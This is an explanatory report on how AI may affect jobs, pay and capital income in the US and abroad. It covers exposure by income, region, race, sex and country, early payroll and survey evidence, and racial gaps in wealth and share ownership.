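About 6 million of the highly exposed workers, or one in five, live in lower-income households, which Kneebone and Holmes define as those with less than 80% of the median income for their area and household size. This definition excludes low earners in higher-income households, such as a part-time bookkeeper married to a surgeon. They find that 12% of lower-income workers have a highly exposed job, compared with 19% of other workers. But half of the highly exposed jobs held by lower-income workers are in office and administrative support, compared with a third of all highly exposed jobs.

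The clerical share also varies by state. Office and administrative jobs make up 61% of lower-income workers' exposed jobs in Hawaii, and more than half in Alaska, Louisiana, Mississippi and Nevada. They make up 43% in Washington State and 37% in Utah, where more of these workers are in business, engineering or computing. If employers mostly use AI to replace routine clerical work, as McKinsey expects, Hawaii's lower-income workers face a greater risk than Utah's, even though overall exposure is similar in the two states (17% and 18%).

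These are also some of the better jobs open to people in lower-income households. In 2023, highly exposed lower-income workers had median earnings of $28,000 a year, compared with $23,000 for all lower-income workers. At roundtables that Kneebone and Holmes held in five cities, some employers and training organisations worried that AI would erode these jobs.

Local figures can mislead because the lower-income threshold, 80% of the median, is also local. More than 40% of highly exposed workers in Gila, Graham and Greenlee counties in Arizona live in lower-income households, compared with fewer than 5% in Mississippi's South Delta. But the Delta is one of the poorest areas in the country. An office salary there is probably enough to lift most households above the threshold, so hardly anybody with an office job counts as lower-income. Many of the same households would count as lower-income in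 Boston.

### Where capital income arrives

Unlike wages, which come from wherever the job is, dividends and capital gains go to wherever the owner lives. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, publishes the amounts of dividends and capital gains that residents of each state and county report. Dividing these totals by the number of tax returns gives a rough measure of how much capital income a place receives.

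Dividends that stay inside a retirement account do not appear on a tax return, so the measure would leave out the $30,000 in Lee's workplace plan. The totals also jump in years when many people sell shares, and a few very rich residents can raise the average for a whole state.

The table compares four places. The exposure columns use Kneebone and Holmes' counts of residents in 2023. The robotics column uses Sartor and colleagues' shares of jobs in 2019, and commuters hold many of the jobs in the District of Columbia. The last column shows only whether each place is above or below the national average in the IRS data.

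| Place | Workers in highly exposed jobs | Workers in highly exposed jobs and lower-income households | Workers in industries highly exposed to robots | Capital income per tax return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 32% | 6.5% | 7% | Above average |
| New York State | 19% | 3.7% | 12% | Above average |
| Kentucky | 16% | 3.1% | 24% | Below average |
| Wyoming | 15% | 3.4% | 31% | Above average |

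Washington, D.C., and New York have both high exposure to AI software and high capital income. Gains from AI might make up for lost wages in each city as a whole, but the gains and losses would mostly fall on different people. Washington has the largest share of workers who are both highly exposed and in a lower-income household. A receptionist there gets nothing from a neighbour's dividends unless the neighbour spends the money locally or the city taxes it.

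AI software threatens fewer jobs in Kentucky than in the other two places, but robots could affect a quarter of the state's jobs, and residents receive relatively little capital income. If robots learn to do warehouse and construction work, Kentucky would have less investment income to make up for lost wages, and less to tax.

Wyoming's figure for capital income doesn't represent most of its residents, because much of the money goes to Teton County, around the ski resort of Jackson Hole. Many wealthy people have settled there, partly because Wyoming has no income tax, and investment income makes up most of the county's personal income. Coal miners elsewhere face the state's exposure to robotics without receiving that investment income.

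### Rural areas and the Black rural South

Physical tasks take up 34% of rural workers' hours and 28% of urban workers', according to EconoTimes's report on McKinsey's November 2026 projections. That six-point gap is about half the gap in physical work between Latino and White workers. McKinsey projects that automation could reach a similar share of work in rural and urban areas, but the effects differ because people do different jobs. Rural workers hold 28% of mail delivery jobs and 28% of dishwashing jobs. About a fifth of Americans live in places the Census Bureau classes as rural, so rural workers are probably overrepresented in both.

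The most direct study of Black workers in the rural South is *Opportunities and Challenges of AI for Black Workers in the Rural South* (2026), by the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank concerned with Black communities. The Joint Center interviewed people who work in education, training and workforce programmes, mainly in Alabama. One theme of the interviews was that Black rural workers are curious about AI. The study also reports that Black workers are overrepresented in 17 of the 30 occupations most vulnerable to automation and underrepresented in the careers at lowest risk.

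*AI Boom Threatens Black Rural Workers* (Brown, 2026), published in the *Washington Informer*, describes AI growth in the South as a risk to Black workers' jobs and to vital local resources. The evidence for the threat to jobs is weaker than the headline suggests. Black workers make up 13.7% of the workforce in fields such as manufacturing, food service and security, compared with 12.3% of the general population, a gap of 1.4 points. These appear to be national figures, and they concern automation in general, much of which would need robots. The interviews can show what training people need and whether they can get it, but they cannot measure job losses.

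The stronger reason for concern is that the Black rural South has little room to absorb job losses. An earlier report, described on the Joint Center's *Tech Policy* page, warned that displacement combined with shrinking employment could worsen the region's already high unemployment and poverty rates. The later study adds that data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are expanding in the same region. Nationally, majority-Black communities are more than twice as likely as majority-White ones to host data centres, according to ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026).

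A county that hosts a data centre may get construction work, some permanent jobs and property tax, and it may also have to supply a lot of water and electricity. The profits, however, go to the company's shareholders, wherever they live. A rural county could therefore contain billions of dollars' worth of AI equipment while its residents report almost no capital income on their tax returns.

### Which countries are most exposed

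Exposure varies much more between countries than between American states. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculated exposure for 141 countries by averaging the ILO's scores for occupations, weighted by each country's mix of jobs. Luxembourg and Singapore score highest, both at about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Netherlands scores 0.34, the United States 0.32, India 0.22 and Burundi, the lowest, 0.14.

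The ranking mostly follows the share of workers in office jobs, which is 61% in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure between countries, and national income alone accounts for 77%. Luxembourg ranks high because of its unusually large finance industry. Nearly 70% of Burundi's exposure comes from subsistence farmers, fishers and gatherers, because there are a great many of them, though each has a low score. AI software will hardly affect most of their work soon, so the ratio of 2.6 between the top and bottom countries probably understates the real difference.

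Murugan and colleagues compared their exposure scores with figures for actual use. A country whose exposure is 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person. But after accounting for income and the white-collar share, the exposure score adds almost nothing to the prediction. The score mainly summarizes how much office work a country does, and is of little further help in predicting where people will adopt AI. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia have no score because the ILO lacks sufficiently detailed job data for them.

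Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with usable data. The median gap is 13.7% of a country's overall exposure. These are four of the countries furthest from that median:

| Country | Women | Men | Women minus men, as a share of national exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0.317 | 0.228 | +34% |
| Philippines | 0.296 | 0.221 | +30% |
| India | 0.200 | 0.224 | −11% |
| Pakistan | 0.197 | 0.234 | −16% |

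The gap tends to be wider in richer countries, as the ILO's figures for high-income countries suggested, and it reverses where most women still work on farms or in household businesses. But income is only a loose guide. The Philippines is much closer to India in income than to Luxembourg, yet it has one of the wider gaps. The gap depends on which jobs women get when they leave farming. Differences between women's and men's shares of white-collar work explain about half of the variation in the gap, and adding sales jobs raises this to 88%. As India and Pakistan grow richer, their gap could well reverse if women move into offices and shops, as they have in Manila.

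### Income that crosses borders

A country can also be exposed through jobs in other countries. Migrants send money home, called remittances, and if they lose their jobs to AI, their families lose income. Murugan and colleagues studied this effect using World Bank estimates of remittances. Tajikistan's own exposure is low, at 0.222, but in 2024 it received remittances equal to 48% of its national output, mostly from Russia, which scores 0.298. Counting remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300. It raises the scores of 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of output.

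The direction is right, but the size looks too large. An average of Tajikistan's own score and that of the countries sending it money, weighted by remittances relative to output, would be only about 0.25. Both figures also depend on the assumption that migrants do the average job in the host country, but many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites, which chatbots barely affect. The same caveat applies to Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, where remittances are about a quarter of output and more than 80% come from the United States. For families receiving this money, robots on American building sites would be a bigger danger than software in American offices.

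Profits cross borders too, usually towards richer countries. Suppose a call centre in Manila replaces 400 agents, who each earn $5,000 a year, with software from an American company that charges $400,000 a year. The agents lose $2 million a year in wages. After paying for the software, the call centre's owners keep the other $1.6 million. If the owners are Filipino, the country as a whole loses $400,000 a year. If the owners are foreign, or foreign clients insist on lower prices, the country loses the whole $2 million, less whatever the agents earn in new jobs. Its loss therefore depends on who owns the call centre as well as who owns the AI.

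The companies that would collect these software fees are based in very few places. Murugan and colleagues note that development of the most advanced AI is concentrated in a few countries, such as the United States and China. Worldwide private investment in AI was nearly $345 billion in 2025, according to Stanford figures that Gioino reports. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

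A company's profits can go to shareholders in other countries. Foreign investors own most of TSMC's shares, so much of what its factories earn leaves Taiwan. The Japanese company SoftBank and MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, have bought stakes in OpenAI. A country with no important AI company can still own part of the industry if its people, pension funds or government buy shares.

Norway's state fund invests the country's oil money abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including shares in the big American technology companies. Norway and Poland are almost equally exposed to AI, at 0.320 and 0.317. If AI moved income from office workers to shareholders in both countries, the Norwegian government would receive part of the gain and could spend it on the people who lost out. Poland has no fund of comparable size, so it would have to raise the money from taxes on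 a smaller wage bill.

The countries with the most to lose are probably those in the middle of the exposure ranking, such as the Philippines and Jamaica. They could lose a lot of wages because they have many clerical and service jobs, often serving foreign clients, and few of their residents own shares in the companies that would gain. People in Burundi own even less, but little of their present income comes from work that AI software can do. Burundi's longer-term risk is that the office jobs that helped other countries grow richer may be scarce by the time its workers are ready for them.

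## Have workers in exposed jobs lost employment or pay so far?

By mid-2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, there was no sign of mass job losses in exposed occupations in the United States. The best evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms, and sorts occupations into five groups by β, the 2023 exposure score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group.

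The losses are among people starting out.

### Fewer first jobs

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

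The 19% and the 16% that newspapers often quote come from different methods. The 16% comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who allowed for shocks to each firm so that a company cutting all its hiring at once would not look like an effect of AI. When they improved their data for the 2026 revision, the within-firm estimates still pointed the same way but were sensitive to the changes, and they now emphasise a simpler comparison. On that measure, the shortfall widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

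Employers have opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers have left or lost their jobs less often, and the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. A wave of layoffs would have raised it. The typical loss in these data is a job never offered, rather than a layoff like Lee's and Morgan's, so counts of dismissed workers would not include it. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

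The kind of AI use seems to matter more than the amount. The Stanford team compared employment growth across occupations using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations as automation or augmentation. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Augmentation had no clear relation to growth for this age group, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. The team suggests that AI is good at knowledge people can write down, such as accounting rules or programming syntax, which is most of what a new graduate brings. Experienced workers also have knowledge that takes years on the job to learn, such as which client will dispute an invoice.

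The effects may be spreading beyond the youngest age group. ADP Research reports that in July 2026, employment of 26-to-30-year-olds was 2.1% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and 1.8% higher in the least exposed jobs. Some of this decline may come from the earlier hiring slowdown, since someone who missed out on a first software job at 23 in 2023 would be 26 in 2026.

### What else could explain the youth gap

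Education is the most serious rival explanation. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. Without adjustments, employment growth for ages 22 to 25 was 18 points lower in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points and was only weakly significant. In a second sample of firms, the gap shrank from 19 points to 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. However, the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI would hurt graduates in particular if it replaces what people learn at college.

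Interest rates look like a weaker explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, which has low exposure to AI, and adjusting for interest rates doesn't change the 18-point difference. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some effects on office hiring.

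Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In the payroll data, controlling for it reduces the 18-point difference only to 15 points. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and fewer junior hires. The Stanford team tried to apply their method to payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the different data sources.

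The evidence from timing is also mixed. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later decline only reversed that boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. It was back near its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and the other 17 points of the decline came afterwards, so the fall went further than a simple return to normal.

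The size of the gap is less certain outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, it was 2 points and could be due to chance. The two sources agree well in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of this disagreement. Some young people who would once have joined a bank or software company may also now do office work in a hospital or school, outside the ADP sample.

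Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment instead. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare recent graduates in June to August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in any of these comparisons, or when they also counted people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking. They found some relation between unemployment and how easily an occupation's work can be done remotely.

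This result doesn't contradict the payroll data, because unemployment rises in a crisis but not necessarily when people start their careers in worse jobs. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café still counts as employed. AI probably explains part of the youth gap, because the gap follows automation so closely and kept widening after interest rates peaked, but nobody has yet measured how much.

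### Women and men

In July 2026, the Stanford and ADP team split its figures by sex for the first time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reports yearly employment growth since late 2022 for ages 22 to 25:

| Occupations | Women | Men | Women behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed group | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |
| Most exposed group | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |

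Young women fell behind young men by nearly as much in the jobs least exposed to AI as in the most exposed. The researchers concluded that AI does not affect women differently from men in similar jobs. Women are more affected because a larger share of them hold exposed jobs. In the sample, 65% of women are in the two most exposed groups, compared with about 51% of men.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this difference in jobs accounts for only a third of the gap, although Lichtenberg says it accounts for most of it. The calculation assumes that the 65% and 51% hold for young workers, and that employment grows at the "most exposed" rate in both exposed groups and at the "least exposed" rate in all other jobs. On these assumptions, women's employment shrinks by about 2.5% a year and men's barely changes. If women had the same mix of jobs as men, their employment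 would still shrink by about 1.6% a year. The rest of the gap comes from slower growth for women at every level of exposure, which nobody has explained.

In contrast, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), published by Pew Research Center in October, found that employment in exposed occupations has grown more for men than for women. It used the Current Population Survey to compare employment in 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years. Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. Carpenters score 0.80, bank tellers 1.64 and software developers 3.10, according to a news report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

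Exposed occupations as a whole grew, but men took nearly all the growth. In Smith's modelled figures, men's employment fell by 4.9% in occupations that score 0 and rose by 17.8% in those that score 3.5. Women's hardly changed at either end. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, gives the change in employment that went with each extra point of exposure, by education:

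| Highest education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no four-year degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

Home health aides score 1.14 on this scale and bank tellers 1.64. Among women with no more than a high school diploma, Pew's estimate implies that employment growth was nearly five percentage points lower for tellers than for health aides. Few men without degrees work in highly exposed jobs, so the men's large percentage gains amount to few jobs. The women's losses matter more because many women without degrees work in secretarial, reception and customer service jobs.

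Pew doesn't claim that AI caused these changes. Employers may have raised their requirements. The total number of women in exposed occupations held roughly steady while the number without degrees fell, so women with degrees may have replaced some of those without. That would hurt women with only a high school diploma, but AI wouldn't be the cause. Still, the pattern is new. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that women's employment in highly exposed occupations grew faster than men's from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT.

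Exposure makes little difference to the gap between young women and young men in the payroll data, but a great deal of difference to the gap between all women and men in Pew's data. Both results can hold because they describe different people over different years. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, while Pew's figures are not limited to the young. If an insurance office doesn't replace a 60-year-old secretary who retires, Pew's data include one fewer woman in an exposed job, but the payroll figures for the young don't change. Pew's baseline is also older, so its comparison includes any changes in offices between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

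The two sources also differ in that Pew compared women with men in the same occupation, while the payroll figures compare them within broad exposure groups, where men and women do different work. Men in the most exposed group are more often in technical jobs such as software development. The Stanford finding of no gap among experienced workers combines both sexes, so gains for older men could hide losses for older women. The payroll data are, however, consistent with Pew's findings on schooling. In occupations with few graduates, the employment gap between exposed and unexposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, so experience seems to protect people without degrees less.

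Women as a whole are still gaining jobs. OPB's *Women are getting most of the new jobs* (2026) reports that 348,000 of the 369,000 American jobs created since the start of President Trump's second term went to women, mostly because health care grew. A woman who loses a reception job may well find one as a health aide, and whether she is better or worse off then depends on pay.

### Pay

In theory, AI could raise or lower wages. Autor and Thompson, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, argue that the direction depends on which tasks the technology takes over. If software answers a billing clerk's routine questions and leaves the disputed bills, the employer needs fewer but more skilled clerks, and pay may rise. Pay may fall, even if nobody loses a job, when software does the difficult part of a translator's work and leaves the checking, because more people can then do the job.

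The largest reported wage effect comes from Apollo Global Management, an investment firm. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) matched government data on average wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to Anthropic's measure of observed coverage. They compared wages in occupations scoring at least 0.5, which employ 5.8 million people, with wages in the rest, before and after 2023. After inflation, wages in the exposed occupations ended up about 6.7% lower than if they had kept pace with the others. Edlich and Slok call this slower growth, but they calculated it from wage levels. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 per worker.

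The lowest-paid quarter of occupations had a relative fall of 10.7%, the largest of any quarter. The highest-paid quarter had no significant fall. Service occupations show a drop of 24.3%, but that figure is based on only about 22 occupations, and Edlich and Slok advise treating it with caution.

If the result for low-paid occupations is right, AI is already cutting the pay of people who are unlikely to own many shares, but there are several reasons to doubt its size. The comparison group includes manual and service jobs whose pay rose quickly when employers struggled to hire after the pandemic, and Edlich and Slok accept that post-pandemic conditions may have affected the results. The government's wage estimates pool three years of employer surveys, which blurs the timing of any change. The meaning of the 6.7% figure is also unclear. The text describes splitting occupations at a score of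 0.5, but the equation appears to use the score itself. If so, 6.7% is the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1, and the effect on real occupations would be smaller because none scores above 0.745.

Edlich and Slok's employment estimate is too imprecise to support their further conclusion that employers have cut pay instead of jobs. They estimate that employment fell by about 6%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 21% to a rise of 11%, so they can't tell a large loss of jobs from none.

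Stanford's payroll data, an independent source on wages, show a much smaller effect on pay. Base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, for young and older workers alike. Average pay can mislead, because it rises when a firm stops hiring juniors, even if nobody gets a raise. So Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, which is the direction Apollo's paper reports. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relation to exposure, and older hires in exposed jobs did slightly better than others.

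Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs, so cuts to these would not appear in the data. The payroll result still deserves more weight than Apollo's because the payroll records follow individuals, while Apollo's data follow occupational averages. Pay in exposed jobs has probably fallen slightly since 2022, but Apollo's data are not strong enough to establish a fall of nearly 7%.

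### Black unemployment and the federal job cuts

None of these studies estimates the effect of AI on employment or pay by race. Pew split its results by sex and education, Apollo by wage level and type of work, and the Stanford paper's main results cover age, sex and region. Sample size is part of the difficulty. The Current Population Survey reaches about 60,000 households a month, and the Stanford team found its data noisy even for young workers in exposed occupations as a whole. Splitting those workers by race would leave very few people in each group.

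Unemployment rates are available by race, but they don't show why people are looking for work. Black women's rate rose from 5.2% in March 2025 to 6.1% in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The exit economy is leaving Black women behind*. The rate for all Black workers was 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026, according to an Economic Policy Institute analysis in The Fulcrum's *Federal Job Cuts Bring Increase in Virginia's Black Unemployment Rate*. *Black Unemployment Is Falling, But the Racial Economic Divide Continues* (Asante-Muhammad, 2026) reports that it then fell to 6% in August, but the labour force also shrank, and people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. *Black workers still feel strains despite October's hiring gains* (Carrillo, 2026) gives 7.0% for September and 6.6% for October, when the rate for White workers was 3.7%.

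Black women's unemployment was much higher than White women's long before chatbots. In a normal month it is about twice as high, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Black Women's Unemployment Has Skyrocketed*. The question is why Black women's unemployment rose in 2025.

Federal job cuts are the best-documented cause. Capital & Main reports that the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce by 12% between September 2024 and January 2026, and that Black Americans held about 19% of federal jobs before the cuts. Black women lost 95,371 federal jobs in 2025, about a third of the total reduction. The Economic Policy Institute's *Black women suffered large employment losses in 2025* uses survey data to attribute the whole net fall in Black women's employment that year to the public sector, mostly the federal government. Black women's private-sector employment rose.

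By a rough comparison, the cuts appear large enough to explain most of the rise in Black women's unemployment. The 95,371 jobs equal about 0.9% of the roughly 11 million Black women in the labour force, and their unemployment rate rose by 0.9 points over the year to March 2026. The match is partly coincidence, because some of the women who left government retired or found other work, and the two periods differ slightly. In the Washington area, where federal jobs are most common, Black unemployment was just under 10% in early 2026.

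The rise in private employment is also the best evidence against AI as the main cause, because companies have access to the same software as the government. AI could still have had a smaller effect. Black women could have lost clerical jobs in private offices while gaining more jobs elsewhere, and a net figure would not show the loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *What's behind rising unemployment for Black workers?* reports that professional and business services, an industry with many exposed jobs, lost 83,000 jobs among all workers, compared with 33,000 in the federal government. AI may have contributed to the losses in that industry, but so may weak demand or cancelled government contracts.

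Slow hiring probably made the damage last longer. Companies have been dismissing few people but also hiring few, which makes it hard for anyone looking for a job to find one. Lichtenberg reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed most of the worsening in young workers' prospects since 2023 to a general drop in job openings, with AI a secondary factor. The same drop would also hurt a 45-year-old woman laid off by a federal agency. Higher interest rates may have contributed to the slowdown, but the unemployment figures can't isolate their effect on the Black–White difference.

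Two other patterns are evidence against a large AI effect on Black unemployment so far. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell about 7% in the South, where more than half of Black Americans live, compared with 21% in the West. And Black unemployment fell between early 2026 and the summer, while the gap for young workers in exposed jobs kept widening.

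## Who owns the capital whose value AI may raise?

The newest evidence on who owns American wealth comes from the 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve published in October 2026. Median net worth was $332,100 for White families, $36,800 for Black families, $79,600 for Hispanic families and $677,600 for Asian families. These figures come from an analysis by the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a think tank, reported in San Bernardino American News' *Black Household Wealth Falls 25%, Widening Racial Gap* (2026). The means in this table come from Urban Institute's *Nine Charts About Wealth Inequality in America* (2026):

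| Families | Median net worth, 2025 | Mean net worth, 2025 | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $332,100 | about $1.7 million | 5.1 |
| Black | $36,800 | $242,500 | 6.6 |
| Hispanic | $79,600 | $334,800 | 4.2 |
| Asian | $677,600 | about $2.2 million | 3.2 |

For every $100 the median White family owned, the median Black family owned about $11. In 2022 the figure was $15, according to Brookings' *Black wealth is increasing but so is the racial wealth gap*.

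Asian and White workers are the most exposed to AI software and belong to the two wealthiest groups. McKinsey expects Black and Latino workers, who belong to the two poorest groups, to lose the largest share of automated hours to displacement.

### Why the Black median fell while the mean rose

Black families were the only group whose median wealth fell between 2022 and 2025. The Urban Institute reports that it dropped 25% after inflation, from $49,100 to $36,800, while their mean wealth increased.

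An invented example of five families shows how median wealth can fall while mean wealth rises. In 2022 the families have $1,000, $10,000, $49,000, $150,000 and $900,000, so the median is $49,000 and the mean is $222,000. Three years later the first family has nothing, the second has $5,000 and the third has $37,000, because they have run down their savings or sold a car. The fourth still has $150,000, and the fifth has $1 million because its shares have risen. The median has fallen to $37,000, but the mean has risen to $238,400.

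CEPR's Algernon Austin suggests that lower values of homes, vehicles and retirement accounts contributed to the fall in the median. The share of Black families with any nonfinancial asset, such as a house or a car, also fell, from 81% to 78.4%. The rise in the mean probably came from a small number of wealthy families. In the table above, the gap between mean and median is widest for Black families. Urban Institute takes the rising mean and falling median as a sign that inequality among Black families is growing.

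Falling incomes may have played a part too. The Federal Reserve reports that median and mean income fell for both Black and Asian families, although median income generally rose. Asian families' median wealth still increased, however. Families who already own a lot can get richer even when they earn less, if their assets rise in price.

The fall also followed an unusually large rise. Black median wealth grew 60% between 2019 and 2022, while the government sent out stimulus cheques and expanded unemployment benefits, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). That growth implies a 2019 median of about $31,000 in 2025 dollars, so the median was still about a fifth higher in 2025 than in 2019.

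### How reliable the figures are

The Federal Reserve interviewed 4,367 families, enough to describe the country but rather few for describing small groups. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) gives the standard errors, which measure how far a sample's result is likely to be from the true value. The median for all families was $211,100 in 2022 (standard error $8,200) and $215,900 in 2025 (standard error $6,400). The reported 2% rise, or $4,800, is smaller than either standard error.

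Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of interviews. If one interview in nine was with a Black family, the standard error of the Black median would be about three times that of the median for all families in percentage terms, or 9% to 12%. The 25% fall would then be just under two standard errors, so a fall is likely, but its true size could be far from 25%. This estimate is rough because the survey deliberately includes extra wealthy families and, in 2022, extra Black, Hispanic and Asian families. The Asian figures are probably the least certain, since Asian families were only about 4% of all families in 2022.

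A separate Federal Reserve survey of individual adults gives some support for the fall. The Economic Policy Institute reports that the share of Black adults who said they were at least doing okay financially dropped from 65% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 2015. The share of White adults who said so rose from 77% to 79%.

Pew Research Center published its own article on these data, *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026), on the morning of 24 November 2026 and had taken it down by that afternoon. The page, now titled *How Household Wealth Varies by Race and Ethnicity in the U.S.* (DeSilver, 2026), has a note that Pew removed the analysis "pending further review", with no reason given. CEPR had published the same 2025 medians six weeks earlier, so the figures above do not depend on the Pew article.

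### Who owns shares

Company shares are a better guide than net worth to who would gain if AI raised profits. The fullest comparison by race is Pew Research Center's *A booming U.S. stock market doesn't benefit all racial and ethnic groups*, which uses the 2022 survey and counts shares in funds and retirement accounts as well as those that families hold directly. Amounts are in 2022 dollars, and the fourth row multiplies the first by the third:

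| | White | Black | Hispanic | All families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families owning any shares | 66% | 39% | 28% | 58% |
| Median holding among owners | $67,800 | $16,500 | $24,500 | $52,000 |
| Mean holding among owners | $568,100 | $80,400 | $97,400 | $489,500 |
| Mean holding, counting non-owners as zero | $375,000 | $31,400 | $27,300 | $283,900 |
| Families with a retirement account | 62% | 35% | 28% | 54% |

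The average White family owned 12 times as much in shares as the average Black family and nearly 14 times as much as the average Hispanic family. Fewer than half of Black families and fewer than half of Hispanic families owned any shares, so the median family in each group owned none. If share prices rise 10%, the average White family gains $37,500 and the average Black family gains $3,100, but the median Black family gains nothing.

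By the same figures, the average Black family held about 11% as much stock as the average American family, and the average Hispanic family about 10%. Each group makes up between a tenth and a seventh of American families, depending on the count, so each owned roughly 1% to 1.5% of family-held stock. Their shares of other businesses seem similarly low. HBCU Money, a blog on Black finance, puts African American households' share of all household-owned private business assets at 1.8% in 2024.

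Ownership among Black families rose from 11% in 1989 to about 38% in 2022, roughly the rate White families had already reached in 1989. Ownership among Hispanic families has stayed between 20% and 30% since 1995.

Asian families are missing from the table because the 2022 report did not give their holdings of particular assets. The quarterly accounts don't show them separately either, but group Asian Americans with American Indians and Pacific Islanders, according to the notes to the New York Fed's *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*. A Census Bureau survey found that 47% of Asian households owned bonds, shares or mutual funds in 2021, compared with 35% of White, 18% of Black and 16% of Hispanic households. This measure is narrower and seems to leave out most retirement accounts, but Asian households rank first on it, as they do on net worth.

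Much of the racial gap in share ownership comes from jobs. Most American shareholders own their shares through a retirement plan, usually one their employer offers, and Black and Hispanic workers are less likely to have access to such a plan, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). Even among families with a retirement account, the median balance in 2022 was $100,000 for White families, $55,600 for Hispanic families and $39,000 for Black families.

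The groups also hold different kinds of wealth. Brookings found that home equity drove the growth of Black wealth, while company shares and business ownership drove that of White wealth. A New York Fed study cited by Pew Research Center found that shares and mutual funds made up 35% of White Americans' financial wealth, compared with 8% for Black Americans and 14% for Hispanic Americans. If AI raises company values, a White family would therefore tend to gain more than a Black family with the same net worth.

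### What changed by 2025, and how much the richest own

The share of families with any stake in the stock market fell from 58% in 2022 to 56% in 2025, and the share holding stocks directly fell from 21% to 19%. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports that the median direct holding among owners rose from $16,400 to $30,000. Part of the increase came from rising prices, and part probably came from owners of small accounts selling their stocks, which left a richer group of owners. The mean direct holding was $524,300, so most of the money is in a small number of very large portfolios.

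These figures cover all races together. The dollar gap between racial groups has probably widened since 2022, because rising stock prices add the most to the largest holdings, and a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, gained about 43% between January 2022 and the end of 2025.

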